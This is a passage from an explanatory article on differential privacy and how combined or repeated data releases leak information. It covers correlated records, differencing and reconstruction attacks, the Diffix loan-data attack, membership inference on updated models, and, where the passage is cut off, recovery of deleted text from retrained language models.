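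DP does not try to prevent such inferences. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, a guide to the privacy guarantees of the 2020 US census. Their example is a large study of smoking and cancer that ended in 1972. Its results imply that a heavy smoker born in 1985 has a raised risk of cancer, but the study cannot have breached the privacy of someone who was not yet born. They conclude that an unwanted inference is a breach only if it happened because the person's own information was in the data. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* argues that counting other inferences as breaches would "define science to be a privacy attack".

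This convincingly answers the charge that a mechanism has mishandled a participant's data, because Dana could not have kept the habits of bankruptcy-page readers secret by staying out of the table. Publishing such a pattern could still harm her if a lender used it to turn down her application. Choosing a value of ε does not settle whether the advertiser should give lenders that opportunity. In *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Han and Wang treat accurate inferences from other people's records as possible disclosures and study how much an adversary can learn this way from differentially private answers.

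The argument is also weaker when the "population" is small. A statement about all smokers is clearly about the world, but a statement about the four people in Dana's household is close to being a fact about Dana, even though it is formally an inference from a group too.

### Labels that depend on one another

*Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical dataset that records who has an infectious disease. Someone who is ill may infect close relatives, who may then infect others. Replacing that person's record does not remove their influence on the data, because the relatives' records still contain strong clues about whether that person is ill. The hypothetical case that DP uses for comparison therefore still carries risk for them. DP limits the difference that their own record makes, but an adversary may be able to infer their illness without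 that record.

*Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) considers a count of flu cases among people who interact socially, where a school or workplace decides whether the whole group takes part. An individual member cannot opt out, and even if they could, their colleagues' records would still reveal something about them.

Suppose Dana and three relatives always share the same label, and the adversary knows this and starts with a 50% probability that the label is a click. The advertiser applies randomized response to each of the four labels independently at ε = 1. If all four published labels are clicks, each one multiplies the odds by e, and the adversary's posterior rises to 98%. An analyst who assumed the labels were independent would have expected at most 73%. The additive advantage also rises, from 0.231 to 0.322.

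Suppose the advertiser had replaced Dana's own label with the default before flipping it. The adversary would still have her relatives' three published clicks, and its posterior that she clicked would be 95%. Using her real label raises this only to 98%, which multiplies the odds by exactly e. Kasiviswanathan and Smith's theorem therefore holds, even though the adversary is almost certain that Dana clicked.

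DP does limit what a release reveals about the household as a whole, through a property called group privacy. If two tables differ in k labels, we can turn one into the other by changing one label at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^ε, so all k changes together multiply it by at most e^(kε). A mechanism with parameter ε for one person therefore has parameter kε for a group of k. For Dana's household this is 4, which corresponds exactly to the 98%. Because the limit loosens as k grows, the difference between a household and a population is one of degree, and a release can reveal a great deal about a large group while revealing little about a small one.

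To give a group of k people the same protection as a single person, the advertiser can divide ε by k. For households of four, randomized response then uses ε = 0.25 and flips 44% of the labels instead of 27%. The standard error of the estimated number of clicks rises from just under 1,000 to about 4,000, against a true total of 30,000. For groups of 100 colleagues, it would be about 100,000, which would make the estimate useless.

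Publishing only a noisy total loses much less accuracy. The Laplace mechanism, a standard DP method, adds to a count random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε. Protecting groups of 100 at an overall ε of 1 takes a standard deviation of about 140 clicks. But if all million labels might depend on one another, the standard deviation rises to 1.4 million. Bai and colleagues point out that even loose dependence among all the records, as with an infectious disease, leads to this result if the data holder treats everyone who might be connected as one group.

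How much an adversary can infer despite differential privacy depends on how the records are related. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2025) repeats an extreme example from earlier work. Bob's medical record contains a secret number j, and the data include 10,000 × j cancer patients. The Laplace mechanism at ε = 0.1 adds noise of about 14 patients to the count, so an adversary who knows this relationship can find j by dividing the noisy count by 10,000 and rounding.

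They also prove, more generally, that when records depend on one another, a mechanism with pure DP can leak almost as much about one record as publishing it unaltered would. They measure leakage as the largest factor, on a log scale, by which a release raises the probability of any value of a secret above its prior. When records are independent, pure DP at ε is equivalent to limiting this leakage to ε for every record. The proof for dependent records uses a table in which there is a fixed chance that everyone's label matches the first person's, and otherwise the remaining labels are nearly random. The mechanism publishes the fraction of 1-labels with Laplace noise. If the table is large enough, a published fraction of zero or less reveals the first person's label.

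Saeidian and colleagues concede that dependence this strong may be pathological, but they show that the result still holds when the chance of a complete match shrinks as the table grows. Their measure considers the most revealing output, which also becomes rarer as complete matches do, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. However, *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016) derives an exact limit on what an adversary can infer when records are positively related in a certain technical sense, and finds that one of the most standard DP mechanisms gives the worst case.

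Dependence between records has also helped attackers on real data. *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, by Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal, describes an attack on records from Gowalla, a social network where users shared their locations. The researchers used friendships between users to infer a person's location from differentially private answers. They concluded that DP "implicitly assumes" that records are independent, and adds too little noise when they are not.

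Frank McSherry, one of the four researchers who proposed DP, objected in the comments below their post. He wrote that DP needs no such assumption because it guarantees only that nothing bad will happen to people as a result of taking part. It hides the data each person contributes, but not all the data about that person. Mittal replied that in social, communication and genetic data, withholding one's own record often fails to keep the information secret, for example when a close relative is in a genetic database. McSherry agreed, but questioned whether a person has the right to suppress a relative's contribution for that reason.

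McSherry is right that the theorem holds for any prior. The claim that DP is meaningful only for independent records still appears in research papers such as *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* (2025). Mittal's point matters to anyone choosing ε, because a patient told that a release is private at ε = 0.1 may well think that nobody can learn their diagnosis from it.

Liu and colleagues propose adjusting the noise according to how strongly the records in each pair depend on each other, which can require less noise than treating all connected people as a group. But their method assumes that the data holder and the adversary both know the strength of this dependence exactly. If the data holder underestimates it, the added noise may be too small, so the protection again depends on correctly describing what the adversary knows.

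## What happens to the estimate when the same data are released again?

In the previous cases, the adversary's side information came from outside the table: a broker's records, a site's log, or the ties within a household. An earlier release from the same table is also side information, but the advertiser provides it. To judge a second release, the advertiser has to start from the adversary's posterior after the first. An estimate that starts again from η(x) ignores what the adversary learned from the first release.

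Starting from the posterior is difficult because the posterior often violates the assumptions that made the first estimate possible. For example, labels that were independent can become dependent once the adversary knows their total.

### Two totals that reveal one label

Suppose that 100 people, including Dana, have fair and independent labels. Dana's row reaches the database a day late, so the advertiser publishes the exact number of clicks among the other 99 people on Monday and among all 100 on Tuesday.

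Busa-Fekete and colleagues' formula for label aggregation applies to each total, with the whole group treated as one bag. It gives an average advantage of 0.0402 for 99 people and 0.0398 for 100. Monday's total gives no advantage for Dana, because she isn't in it. A reviewer who looked at each release separately would probably approve both, and might expect the two together to give an advantage of about 0.04 for Dana.

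But suppose Monday's total is 52. Tuesday's total is then 53 if Dana clicked and 52 if she did not, so the adversary learns her label for certain. Its advantage is 0.5, the largest possible for a fair label.

| What the adversary sees | Advantage for Dana | Average advantage for the other 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's total only | 0 | 0.0402 |
| Tuesday's total only | 0.0398 | 0.0398 |
| Both totals | 0.5 | 0.0402 |

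The estimate for Tuesday relies on the other 99 people to hide Dana. Their total number of clicks has a standard deviation of about 5, so an adversary who doesn't know the total can hardly notice a difference of one. After Monday, the adversary knows the total exactly, so the other 99 people no longer hide Dana.

Bayes' rule shows where the error enters. Writing z₁ and z₂ for the two releases,

posterior odds = prior odds × [P(z₁ | y = 1) / P(z₁ | y = 0)] × [P(z₂ | y = 1, z₁) / P(z₂ | y = 0, z₁)].

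The last ratio is conditional on the first release. A separate estimate for Tuesday leaves out z₁ and uses P(z₂ | y = 1) / P(z₂ | y = 0). For a total of 53, this is the probability that 52 of the other 99 people clicked divided by the probability that 53 did, which is 53/47, or about 1.13. This would raise the probability that Dana clicked from 50% to 53%. But given Monday's total of 52, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 0, so the true ratio is infinite.

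This was hard to foresee from Monday's release, which changed each of the 99 people's probability of a click only from 50% to 52.5%. But the release also made their labels dependent on each other, so anyone who knows 98 of them can work out the last. Analyzing people one at a time reveals the small change in each probability but not this dependence.

*Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy* (Breutigam and Reischuk, 2026) identifies this as a general problem for analyses that rely on the adversary's uncertainty about the data. Each further answer can reveal something about the other people's records, which leaves less uncertainty to protect the next answer. Exact answers make the problem worse because they add no new randomness. Earlier work by Bhaskar and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring the database to change substantially between queries, but the advertiser's table hardly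 changes from month to month.

Reshuffled bags have the same weakness. Suppose four people, A, B, C and D, have fair labels, and the first export puts A with B and C with D. There are 16 possible sets of labels, and an adversary can work out all four labels from the two published fractions in 4 of them. The software then reshuffles for a second partner and puts A with C and B with D. An adversary who sees both exports can work out every label in 14 of the 16 cases. The additive advantage is 0.25 with either export alone and 0.44 with both.

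### The employer who counts twice

Steinke and Ullman's post *Why Privacy Needs Composition* gives a more familiar version of the two totals. Someone starts a new job and joins the employer's health insurance plan. The employer asks the insurer how many employees have submitted claims for a certain condition, such as pregnancy or drug addiction, and the insurer answers 417. This reveals very little about the new employee as long as the employer does not know how many of the others have the condition. But the employer asked the same question the day before and the answer was 416, which suggests that the new employee has the condition.

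This is a differencing attack. Insurers and statistical offices often suppress small counts, for example by replacing them with "less than 5". *What is Aggregate?* (2021), a draft textbook chapter that grew out of course material by Jonathan Ullman and Adam Smith, explains that this doesn't stop the attack. Even if suppression hides the number of employees who joined on 10 December, someone can subtract the number who joined before 10 December from the number who joined before 11 December, since both counts are large enough to be released. Nobody has to request these counts as an attack, because a system that reports a running count publishes such a pair whenever one person joins.

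The advertiser's monthly reports work the same way. If ten people join the table between two reports and nobody leaves, subtracting the earlier total from the later one gives the exact number of clicks among those ten. The advertiser has in effect published a bag of ten that nobody reviewed. At a 3% click rate, there is a 74% chance that none of the ten clicked, in which case the total reveals all ten labels.

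In an earlier post, *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* (2020), Steinke and Ullman distinguish assumptions about nature, the process that generates the data, from assumptions about the adversary. A statistician who assumes that records are independent is making an assumption about nature, and can correct a published study if that assumption turns out to be wrong. A privacy analyst might instead assume that the adversary doesn't know last month's total. Later events can make that assumption false, and by then nobody can withdraw what the adversary has learned.

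### From no leakage to the whole table

In the differencing attack, each release leaks a little, and together they expose one person. Bai and colleagues construct mechanisms that can reveal the entire dataset when run a second time, even though a single run leaks nothing under an accepted type of privacy definition.

Average-case, or posterior-based, definitions limit what an adversary can learn from a release if the adversary's prior belongs to a set that the data holder has chosen. The best-known family is Pufferfish, which Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proposed. The data holder lists pairs of secrets, such as "Dana clicked" and "Dana did not click", and a set of priors. For every prior in the set, a release may change the odds between the two secrets by a factor of at most e^ε. If the posterior for every secret equals the prior, the leakage is zero.

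For the first construction, suppose that Dana's label is the only secret and there is only one prior. The mechanism publishes two complete tables. In the left one Dana clicked, and in the right one she did not. One of them is the real table. The other is a decoy, which the mechanism draws from the prior among all tables where Dana has the opposite label. The probability of publishing a left table L and a right table R is

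P(L | Dana clicked) × P(R | Dana did not click),

whichever of the two is real. The likelihood ratio for Dana's label is therefore exactly 1, and the adversary learns nothing about it.

If the advertiser runs the mechanism again, it keeps the real table in the same position and draws a new decoy for the other. As soon as the decoy changes, the adversary knows which table is real. Bai and colleagues prove that this takes at most 1 + 1/(1 − q) runs on average, where q is the highest probability of any single table given Dana's label. With three fair labels, q is 1/4 and the average is 2.33 runs. With a million uncertain labels, q is practically zero, so the second run almost always reveals the real table.

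A single run of this mechanism already exposes other people, because if Bob's label is the same in both tables, it must be his real label. A data holder who listed everyone's label as a secret would reject the mechanism for that reason, so listing more secrets seems like an easy fix. Bai and colleagues therefore give a second construction, in which every label is a secret and all labels are fair and independent.

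This mechanism flips a coin to decide which of two things to publish. One is a list of comparisons, which shows whether each other person's label differs from Dana's. The other is a parity, which shows whether the number of clicks is odd. If the table has an even number of people, the parity leaves Dana out. With three people, there are few enough cases to check by hand.

| Labels of Dana, Bob and Carol | Bob differs from Dana | Carol differs from Dana | Number of clicks is odd |
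|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | no | no | no |
| 0, 0, 1 | no | yes | yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | yes | no | yes |
| 0, 1, 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 1, 0, 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1, 0, 1 | yes | no | no |
| 1, 1, 0 | no | yes | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | no | no | yes |

Suppose the real labels are 1, 0, 1. If the mechanism publishes the comparisons, the adversary learns that Bob's label differs from Dana's and that Carol's matches Dana's. Two rows fit, 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1. Each person clicked in exactly one of them, so the probability for every label is still 50%. If the mechanism publishes the parity instead, the adversary learns that the number of clicks is even. Four rows fit, and each person clicked in exactly two of them, so every probability is still 50%. But only 1, 0, 1 fits both outputs, so an adversary who sees both learns every label.

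The same reasoning works for larger tables. The comparisons always leave two candidates, each with every label the reverse of the other's, and the parity rules out one of them. The adversary therefore needs both types of output. The first run produces one type, and each later run has a 50% chance of producing the other, so getting both takes three runs on average, though two are enough half the time.

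For a million people, the comparisons reduce the number of possible tables from 2 to the power of a million to two. Under the definition, the leakage is still zero because each label's probability, taken separately, has not changed. The parity was harmless when the labels were independent, but after the comparisons it reveals every label.

A data holder could rule out the comparisons by adding "Bob's label is the same as Dana's" to the list of secrets. But the list has no natural end, because any informative release changes the probability of some statement about the table.

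Adding priors seems more promising. A data holder would normally start with a best guess at the true distribution and include others close to it in case the guess is slightly wrong. Suppose again that the only secret is Dana's label, and that the set contains every prior in which Bob's chance of having clicked is between 40% and 60%, whether or not Dana clicked. Bai and colleagues' third construction can then be a mechanism that publishes two answers to the question "Did Bob click?", one true and the other a coin flip. The true answer comes first if Dana clicked and second if she did not.

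Under any of these priors, an output is at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as probable with one value of Dana's label as with the other. The mechanism therefore satisfies Pufferfish with an ε of about 0.41, and an adversary who initially assigns each value a 50% probability ends between 40% and 60%. When the mechanism runs again, the true answer stays the same, but the coin flip may change. Once the coin flip changes, which also takes three runs on average, its position reveals Dana's label.

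To exclude the mechanism, the data holder would have to include priors in which Bob almost certainly clicked and others in which he almost certainly did not. Bai and colleagues find that making combined releases safe by extending the set of priors requires including such priors for every comparable group of datasets, even priors the data holder considers unrealistic. The mechanisms then need much more noise. If the set contains every prior in which people's records are independent, Pufferfish becomes differential privacy.

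### A published column that unlocks the rest

The mechanisms so far take no outside input. In an interactive system, an analyst sees one answer before choosing the next question, so a question can depend on what earlier answers revealed about the data. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* describes how this process, called adaptive composition, can break an average-case guarantee even when the first release satisfies differential privacy.

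Suppose the table holds a million fair and independent labels. A mechanism lets a user submit a guess at the whole column and returns the true labels if the guess is right for at least 51.25% of the rows. Otherwise it returns nothing.

An adversary who knows only that the labels are fair will guess correctly for about 500,000 rows, with a standard deviation of 500. The probability of reaching 512,500, which is 25 standard deviations above the average, is less than 1 in 10^100. Used alone, the mechanism therefore practically always returns nothing and satisfies an average-case version of differential privacy.

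But suppose the advertiser has already published the labels with randomized response at ε = 0.1. Each published label has a 52.5% chance of being correct, so about 525,000 of the million are correct. An adversary can submit the published column as its guess, which is almost certain to pass the threshold, which would make the mechanism return all million labels.

Randomized response met its guarantee, moving the adversary's belief about each label from 50% to only 52.5% or 47.5%. It also left the labels independent of one another, which an exact total would not have done. But the second mechanism was safe only while nobody could predict the column even slightly better than chance, and a million small shifts in belief make such a prediction easy. Steinke and Ullman conclude that the analysis of the second mechanism must use the distribution of the labels given the first output. That distribution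 may be very different from the one the data holder assumed, so a guarantee for the original distribution no longer applies.

*The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* has an example closer to normal data analysis. The statistic is a weighted sum of the correlations between each feature and the secret label, similar to what an analyst would calculate to test a linear prediction rule. Suppose 1,000 people have 100,000 features each, and every feature and label is +1 or −1 at random. If the analyst sets each weight to +1 or −1 without looking at the data, one person's row typically contributes about 316 to the sum, so noise on that scale seems sufficient.

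But if the weights are Dana's own features, her row contributes +100,000 or −100,000, depending on her label. The other rows together contribute a random amount with a standard deviation of only about 10,000, so the sum reveals her label. This happens even though the data fit the assumed distribution perfectly, because the choice of weights violates the assumption that the analyst knew nothing about any individual. An earlier release could supply such weights. According to the post, a relative's genome might be enough when the data are genetic.

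### Contrived mechanisms and ordinary counts

No sensible organisation would publish its table next to a decoy, and Bai and colleagues call their own examples pathological. Steinke and Ullman concede that a mechanism that returns the whole dataset in response to a good guess may seem contrived. They present it as a simple stand-in for any algorithm that usually behaves well but fails completely on some rare inputs.

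These constructions show that approval under an average-case definition puts no general limit on what two approved releases reveal together, though they don't show how quickly a typical pair would fail. The advertiser could still analyse a particular pair jointly, as in the table of Monday's and Tuesday's totals. But it would have to repeat the work for every new combination, and it can't include releases it doesn't know about, such as statistics from the site's own log.

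A simpler safeguard stores each output and returns it whenever someone repeats the request. This would stop attacks that depend on running one mechanism several times. It would not stop two teams from separately publishing the comparisons and the parity, neither of which leaks anything by itself. It would not have helped the new employee either, because the insurer's data had changed between the two requests.

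Ordinary counts can also expose much more than one bit about someone. Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, formalize a requirement from the European Union's data protection law. In their definition, an adversary singles someone out if it uses a release to find a description that matches exactly one person in the data and would have been very unlikely to match anyone by chance. They prove that one exact count is always secure by this definition, but a set of counts may not be, even if its size grows only slightly faster than log n, where n is the number of people.

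Suppose a million people have each answered 40 yes-or-no questions at random. The first count is the number who answered yes to all of the first 20 questions, and there is a 37% chance that this is exactly one person. The next 20 counts are the numbers of people in that group who also answered yes to question 21, to question 22, and so on. If the group has one member, each of these counts is 0 or 1 and reveals that person's answer to one more question. The 21 counts then give the adversary all 40 of that person's answers, a combination that had about a one in a million chance of matching anybody.

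Suppressing small counts fails here too. The adversary can choose a group that covers about half the population, such as everyone who gave an odd number of yes answers, and ask for its size. It then adds the same group to each of its other questions, such as how many people belong to the group or answered yes to all of the first 20 questions. Every answer is now close to 500,000, and subtracting the size of the large group recovers the small counts. The attack works if exactly one of the people the adversary is looking for is outside the large group, which has a probability of at least 18%. The adversary can raise its chances by trying other patterns.

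Exact counts can also undermine a later release that satisfies differential privacy. *Blowfish Privacy* (He, Machanavajjhala and Ding, 2013) describes a table that sorts people into many categories. Earlier releases gave the exact combined total for categories 1 and 2, for categories 2 and 3, and so on. These totals may not determine any single category's count, but anyone who learned one exact count could work out all the others.

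Suppose the data holder instead publishes every category's count with independent Laplace noise that has a standard deviation of about 14, the usual amount for one count at ε = 0.1. The first noisy count is one estimate of the first true count. The adversary gets another by subtracting the second noisy count from the first exact total, and can use the exact totals to turn every other noisy count into a further estimate. With 10,000 categories, this gives 10,000 independent estimates, whose average has a standard deviation of only 0.14. Rounding that average almost always gives the true first count, and the adversary can then calculate the other counts from the exact totals.

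The noisy release still satisfies differential privacy, but no table that differs from the real one in just one person's category fits the earlier exact totals. To keep those totals the same, adding one person to category 1 requires removing one from category 2, adding one to category 3, and so on to the end of the list. Any two tables with different counts that fit the totals therefore differ in at least 5,000 people's records. Moving one person to another category changes two counts, so the release as a whole has an ε of 0.2. For a group of 5,000 people, the limit on the likelihood ratio is e^1000, which gives no practical protection.

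## What have attackers recovered by combining releases?

Researchers have combined releases to attack census records, a bank's loan data and language models. The earlier examples were more artificial, since the reshuffled bags and repeated totals were imaginary and Bai and colleagues designed their mechanisms to fail. Some of the researchers' attacks recover secrets, such as a person's occupation or a passage of deleted text. Others only detect membership, meaning whether a particular record was in the data. Membership can be sensitive too, for example if everyone in the dataset has the same disease.

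### Two anonymised tables

Organisations that share records of individuals often remove the names and make other details less precise. The most common rule for this is k-anonymity. The data holder takes the details that an outsider could look up, such as age and postcode, and replaces them with broader categories until every person has the same categories as at least k − 1 others. It leaves the sensitive column, such as a diagnosis, unchanged. Someone who knows Dana's age and postcode can therefore find her group but can't tell which row is hers.

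Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, studied what happens when two organisations independently publish such tables about overlapping populations. Suppose that Dana, who is 34, has visited two clinics about the same condition. Each clinic publishes a table with k = 4, and these are the groups that match her:

| Clinic A, ages 30 to 39 | Clinic B, ages 25 to 34 |
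|---|---|
| Asthma | Migraine |
| Depression | Eczema |
| Diabetes | Depression |
| Asthma | Migraine |

An employer who knows that Dana went to both clinics can compare the conditions listed for her group in each table. Clinic A's table lists asthma, depression and diabetes, and clinic B's lists migraine, eczema and depression. Only depression is in both, so the employer learns her diagnosis, although either table alone would have left three possibilities. This intersection attack works because the tables give exact diagnoses and an outsider can tell which group Dana belongs to.

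Ganta and colleagues tried the attack on two census datasets, Adult (30,162 people) and IPUMS (70,187 people), with occupation as the secret. From each dataset they drew two random subsets that shared 5,000 people, and anonymised the subsets separately. At k = 5, the attack left only one possible occupation for around 12% of the 5,000 overlapping people in Adult and around 60% in IPUMS. It narrowed the possibilities to four or fewer for more than 60% of them in Adult and around 95% in IPUMS.

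The difference arises partly because Adult has only 14 occupations, compared with 247 in IPUMS, so two large groups in Adult are likely to have many occupations in common. The IPUMS groups contained close to 40 people on average, far more than the required five, but the attack still exposed most of the people it targeted.

These percentages depend on the attacker always finding the right group. For one common way of forming groups, a simple guessing method found the right one about 70% of the time. The percentages also include anyone whose group in a single table already had only one occupation, so the second table did not cause every exposure.

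Stricter versions of k-anonymity did better but still exposed many people. One, ℓ-diversity, requires a variety of sensitive values in each group, but varied lists from two releases can still have only one value in common. Another, t-closeness, requires the mix of values in each group to resemble the mix in the whole table. Both made the data much less precise. At k = 10, the average IPUMS group grew from 45 people to about 450 under the ℓ-diversity setting tested, and to almost 1,300 under t-closeness.

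Other researchers had already tried to protect anonymised tables against side information by assuming a limit on how much the adversary has, measured by the length of the shortest logical formula that expresses it. A fact such as "if Bob has flu, so does Carol" needs only a short formula. But another clinic's table contains information about every patient in it, so the formula grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Ganta and colleagues point out that these models therefore don't cover independent releases. Methods that account for earlier publications don't cover them either, because the data holder must know what those publications were. Ganta and colleagues do not call this a flaw in the anonymisation schemes, whose designers had not intended them for such cases.

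### Rebuilding a column from noisy counts

The intersection attack relies on exact values, so adding noise can hinder it. But in 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that a small amount of noise is not enough if the attacker gets many answers. According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020), a blog post that explains the proof, their result led directly to the definition of differential privacy.

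Suppose an attacker knows the features of n people and wants to learn their labels, which record whether each person clicked. The attacker can ask how many people with certain features clicked, but can't ask about anyone by name. If no two people have the same features, the attacker can still use those features to select any subset of the n people.

In Dinur and Nissim's first attack, the attacker asks for the number of clicks in every possible subset of people, then looks for any column of labels consistent with all the answers. Suppose there are 100 people and every answer is within 5 of the true count. A consistent column's counts must also be within 5 of the answers, so they can differ from the true counts by at most 10. If a column had more than 20 wrong labels, at least 11 would be wrong in the same direction, say 0 instead of 1, and its count for a subset of 11 such people would be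 off by 11. Any consistent column therefore has at least 80 correct labels.

This attack is impractical because 100 people have more than 10^30 subsets. In the second attack, the attacker asks about randomly chosen subsets, and needs only a number of them proportional to n. The answers have to be more accurate, but the calculation is ordinary algebra. Suppose three people have labels a, b and c, and the exact counts are

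a + b = 1, b + c = 1, a + c = 2.

Adding the first and third equations and subtracting the second gives 2a = 2, so a = 1, and then b = 0 and c = 1. None of the questions was about a single person. In general, each answer is a linear equation in the unknown labels:

answers = Q × labels + noise,

where Q is a table of 0s and 1s that has a row for each question and a column for each person. An entry is 1 if the question covers that person. The attacker knows Q, so it has to solve a system of linear equations with small errors. Dinur and Nissim used linear programming, a standard way of solving such problems under constraints, to find values between 0 and 1 that fit the answers. The attacker then rounds each value to the nearest label.

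A simpler calculation shows how much noise this can overcome. Suppose the attacker gets m answers, each about a random half of the people, with independent noise of standard deviation σ. If m is well above n, ordinary least squares estimates each label with a standard error of roughly

2σ/√(m − n).

For example, suppose 10,000 people each have a label of 0 or 1, with both equally likely, and an attacker has 50,000 answers with noise of standard deviation σ = 20. A typical true count is about 2,500, so most answers are within 1% of the truth. The standard error of each estimated label is 0.2, and rounding gives the correct label for about 99.4% of the people. If σ is 100, the standard error is 1 and only 69% of the labels are correct, but about a million answers bring the standard error back to 0.2. To prevent this kind of recovery, the noise therefore has to grow roughly in proportion to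 the square root of the number of answers.

Dinur and Nissim's theorem is stronger because it does not require the errors to be independent or to average out. If every answer is within E of the truth, the number of wrong labels is at most proportional to E², so the attacker recovers nearly the whole column whenever E is much smaller than √n. Dwork, McSherry and Kunal Talwar later showed that the attacker can do this even if a quarter of the answers have much larger errors.

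Dwork and Nissim write in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that unless the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of people, avoiding a breach takes so much noise that the database becomes "almost useless". That is too pessimistic for large totals. For the advertiser's million rows, √n is 1,000, about the same as the standard error of the estimated total under randomized response at ε = 1. An error of that size is tolerable in a total of 30,000 clicks, but it is five times a count of 200 clicks on one website.

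Reconstruction is possible only if the questions differ enough from one another, as questions about random subsets almost always do. Counts of people who share several characteristics, such as blue eyes, brown hair and an August birthday, can also differ enough. But a histogram, which puts each person in only one category, needs much less noise to satisfy differential privacy. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* offers the rule of thumb that an attack is probably possible if the number of published values is much larger than the number of people.

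A release can prevent reconstruction and still violate privacy. Suppose the advertiser picks a random half of the people, answers every question from their unaltered labels, and doubles the counts. If the labels are like fair coin flips, no attacker can expect to recover much more than 75% of them, because the other half can only be guessed. Yet the answers may reveal the label of every person in the sample. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* adds that membership attacks can succeed even when the noise is well above √n.

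### The attack on Diffix

Diffix, a commercial system from Aircloak, let analysts ask an unlimited number of counting questions about a confidential database. It added noise to the counts, suppressed small ones, and restricted the kinds of questions analysts could ask. The noise depended on the wording of the question and the records it covered, so analysts could not average the noise away by repeating a question. Aircloak said that the French data protection authority had evaluated the system and found that it met the European standard for anonymity.

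From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks. In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) targeted a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They knew the clients' identification numbers and wanted to learn which loans had a particular status.

The main difficulty was asking about random subsets of clients. Listing the clients in a subset would take many conditions, and Diffix added more noise for each condition. Cohen and Nissim instead used arithmetic on the clients' identification numbers. A typical question multiplied each number by a prime, raised the result to a power, and selected the clients for whom a certain digit was even. This selected an almost random subset with a single condition.

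They asked 3,500 such questions about 73 clients whose numbers were between 2000 and 3000. Diffix added noise with a standard deviation of 4 to each answer. The linear program correctly recovered the loan status of all 73. It also made no errors in three other ranges, which contained 110, 130 and 142 clients. This is probably because, by the least-squares formula, 3,500 answers about 73 people reduce noise of 4 to a standard error of roughly 0.15 for each label, so rounding is nearly always correct.

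In simulations with 100 people, the attack recovered more than 95% of the labels after 1,150 questions and more than 99% after 2,050 when the noise was 4. With 2,550 questions, accuracy fell below 99% when the noise reached 5 and below 95% when it reached 7. Cohen and Nissim also simulated an attacker who did not know the identification numbers. Among 100 possible numbers, the attacker correctly identified 11 of the 12 that belonged to clients and wrongly included no others.

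Aircloak said it had fixed the problem. *Diffix Elm* (2022), which describes a later version of the system, still lists a form of this attack. The attacker must know every value in the columns that identify people, and those columns must contain text with many randomly assigned characters, such as a random user ID. These conditions make the attack harder, but a database with such IDs could still be at risk. The US Census Bureau did a much larger reconstruction in 2018 from its own published tables.

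### Detecting who joined the training data

A company that retrains a model on new data makes another release from overlapping records. The simplest attacks on successive versions use the same subtraction as the differencing attack. Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* that this subtraction also works on averages, where it gives the average for the newly added people alone. One person's influence is much easier to detect in that average because it covers far fewer people.

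Attackers can compare two versions of a model much as they compare two averages. Jagielski and colleagues measured each version's loss on a particular record, meaning how badly it predicts the record's label. If the loss drops sharply after an update, the record was probably in the new data. They trained a simple model on 1,000 pictures of clothing and updated it with 10 more. An attacker who saw only the updated model could tell whether a picture was among the new ones with 52% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. With both versions, the accuracy was 79%. It was 70% when the update contained 320 pictures, because each picture then had less influence.

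The attack needs the size of the loss before and after the update. Jagielski and colleagues prove that, under realistic assumptions, the earlier model does not help an attacker who knows only whether each version classifies the picture correctly. The 79% also relies on the favourable assumption that the attacker had a collection of pictures that included those in the update, although it did not know which they were. The attacker used this collection to decide how large a drop in the loss should count as evidence.

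Adding more data later does not necessarily hide someone who joined earlier. Suppose an organisation adds n people each month and publishes the average of everyone so far. Five times the May average minus four times the April average gives the exact average for the people who joined in May. Michel, Basu and Kaufmann prove in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) that, for data with a bell-curve distribution, the best test of whether someone joined in May uses only this difference. Its power depends on n and on how unusual the person's data are, but not on how many monthly averages follow. An attacker who sees only December's average has to detect one person among 12n, which gets harder as the total grows.

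The researchers extended the test to models and used it to look for leakage from a classifier they had trained with differential privacy at ε = 8. As the number of published versions increased, only their test, which compared the versions just before and after the update, continued to detect leakage. Unlike an ordinary attacker, the researchers knew when the record might have entered the data, could read the models' internal parameters, and had chosen an unusually detectable record.

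An attacker may also be able to work out when a record entered or left the data, which could reveal when a patient became ill. *Timing is Everything* (2026) describes an attack that does this by querying successive versions of a model. Even with a random half of the versions, the attack identified the times of individual changes with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 73%. It missed some changes because a record could enter or leave between two of the versions it queried.

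Removing some people's records from a model's training data at their request can reduce the privacy of others whose records remain. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) compares the model's confidence in the correct label before and after such a removal. This confidence changes differently for records still in the training data than for records that were never there, so an attacker can use the change to tell them apart.

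### Recovering deleted text

The attacks on models described so far only test whether a record the attacker already has was in the data, but attacks on language models can recover text the attacker does not have. Privacy laws in Europe and California give people a right to have their data deleted, so a company may have to remove a passage from a model it has already released. The most thorough method is exact unlearning, in which the company retrains the model without the passage. The new model contains no trace of it, but anyone who kept the old model can compare the two.

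Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, tested this with two language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B, and three standard collections of text. They trained each model further on a whole collection, then started again from the original model and trained it without 10% of the passages. The attacker knew the first half of every deleted passage and tried to generate the rest.

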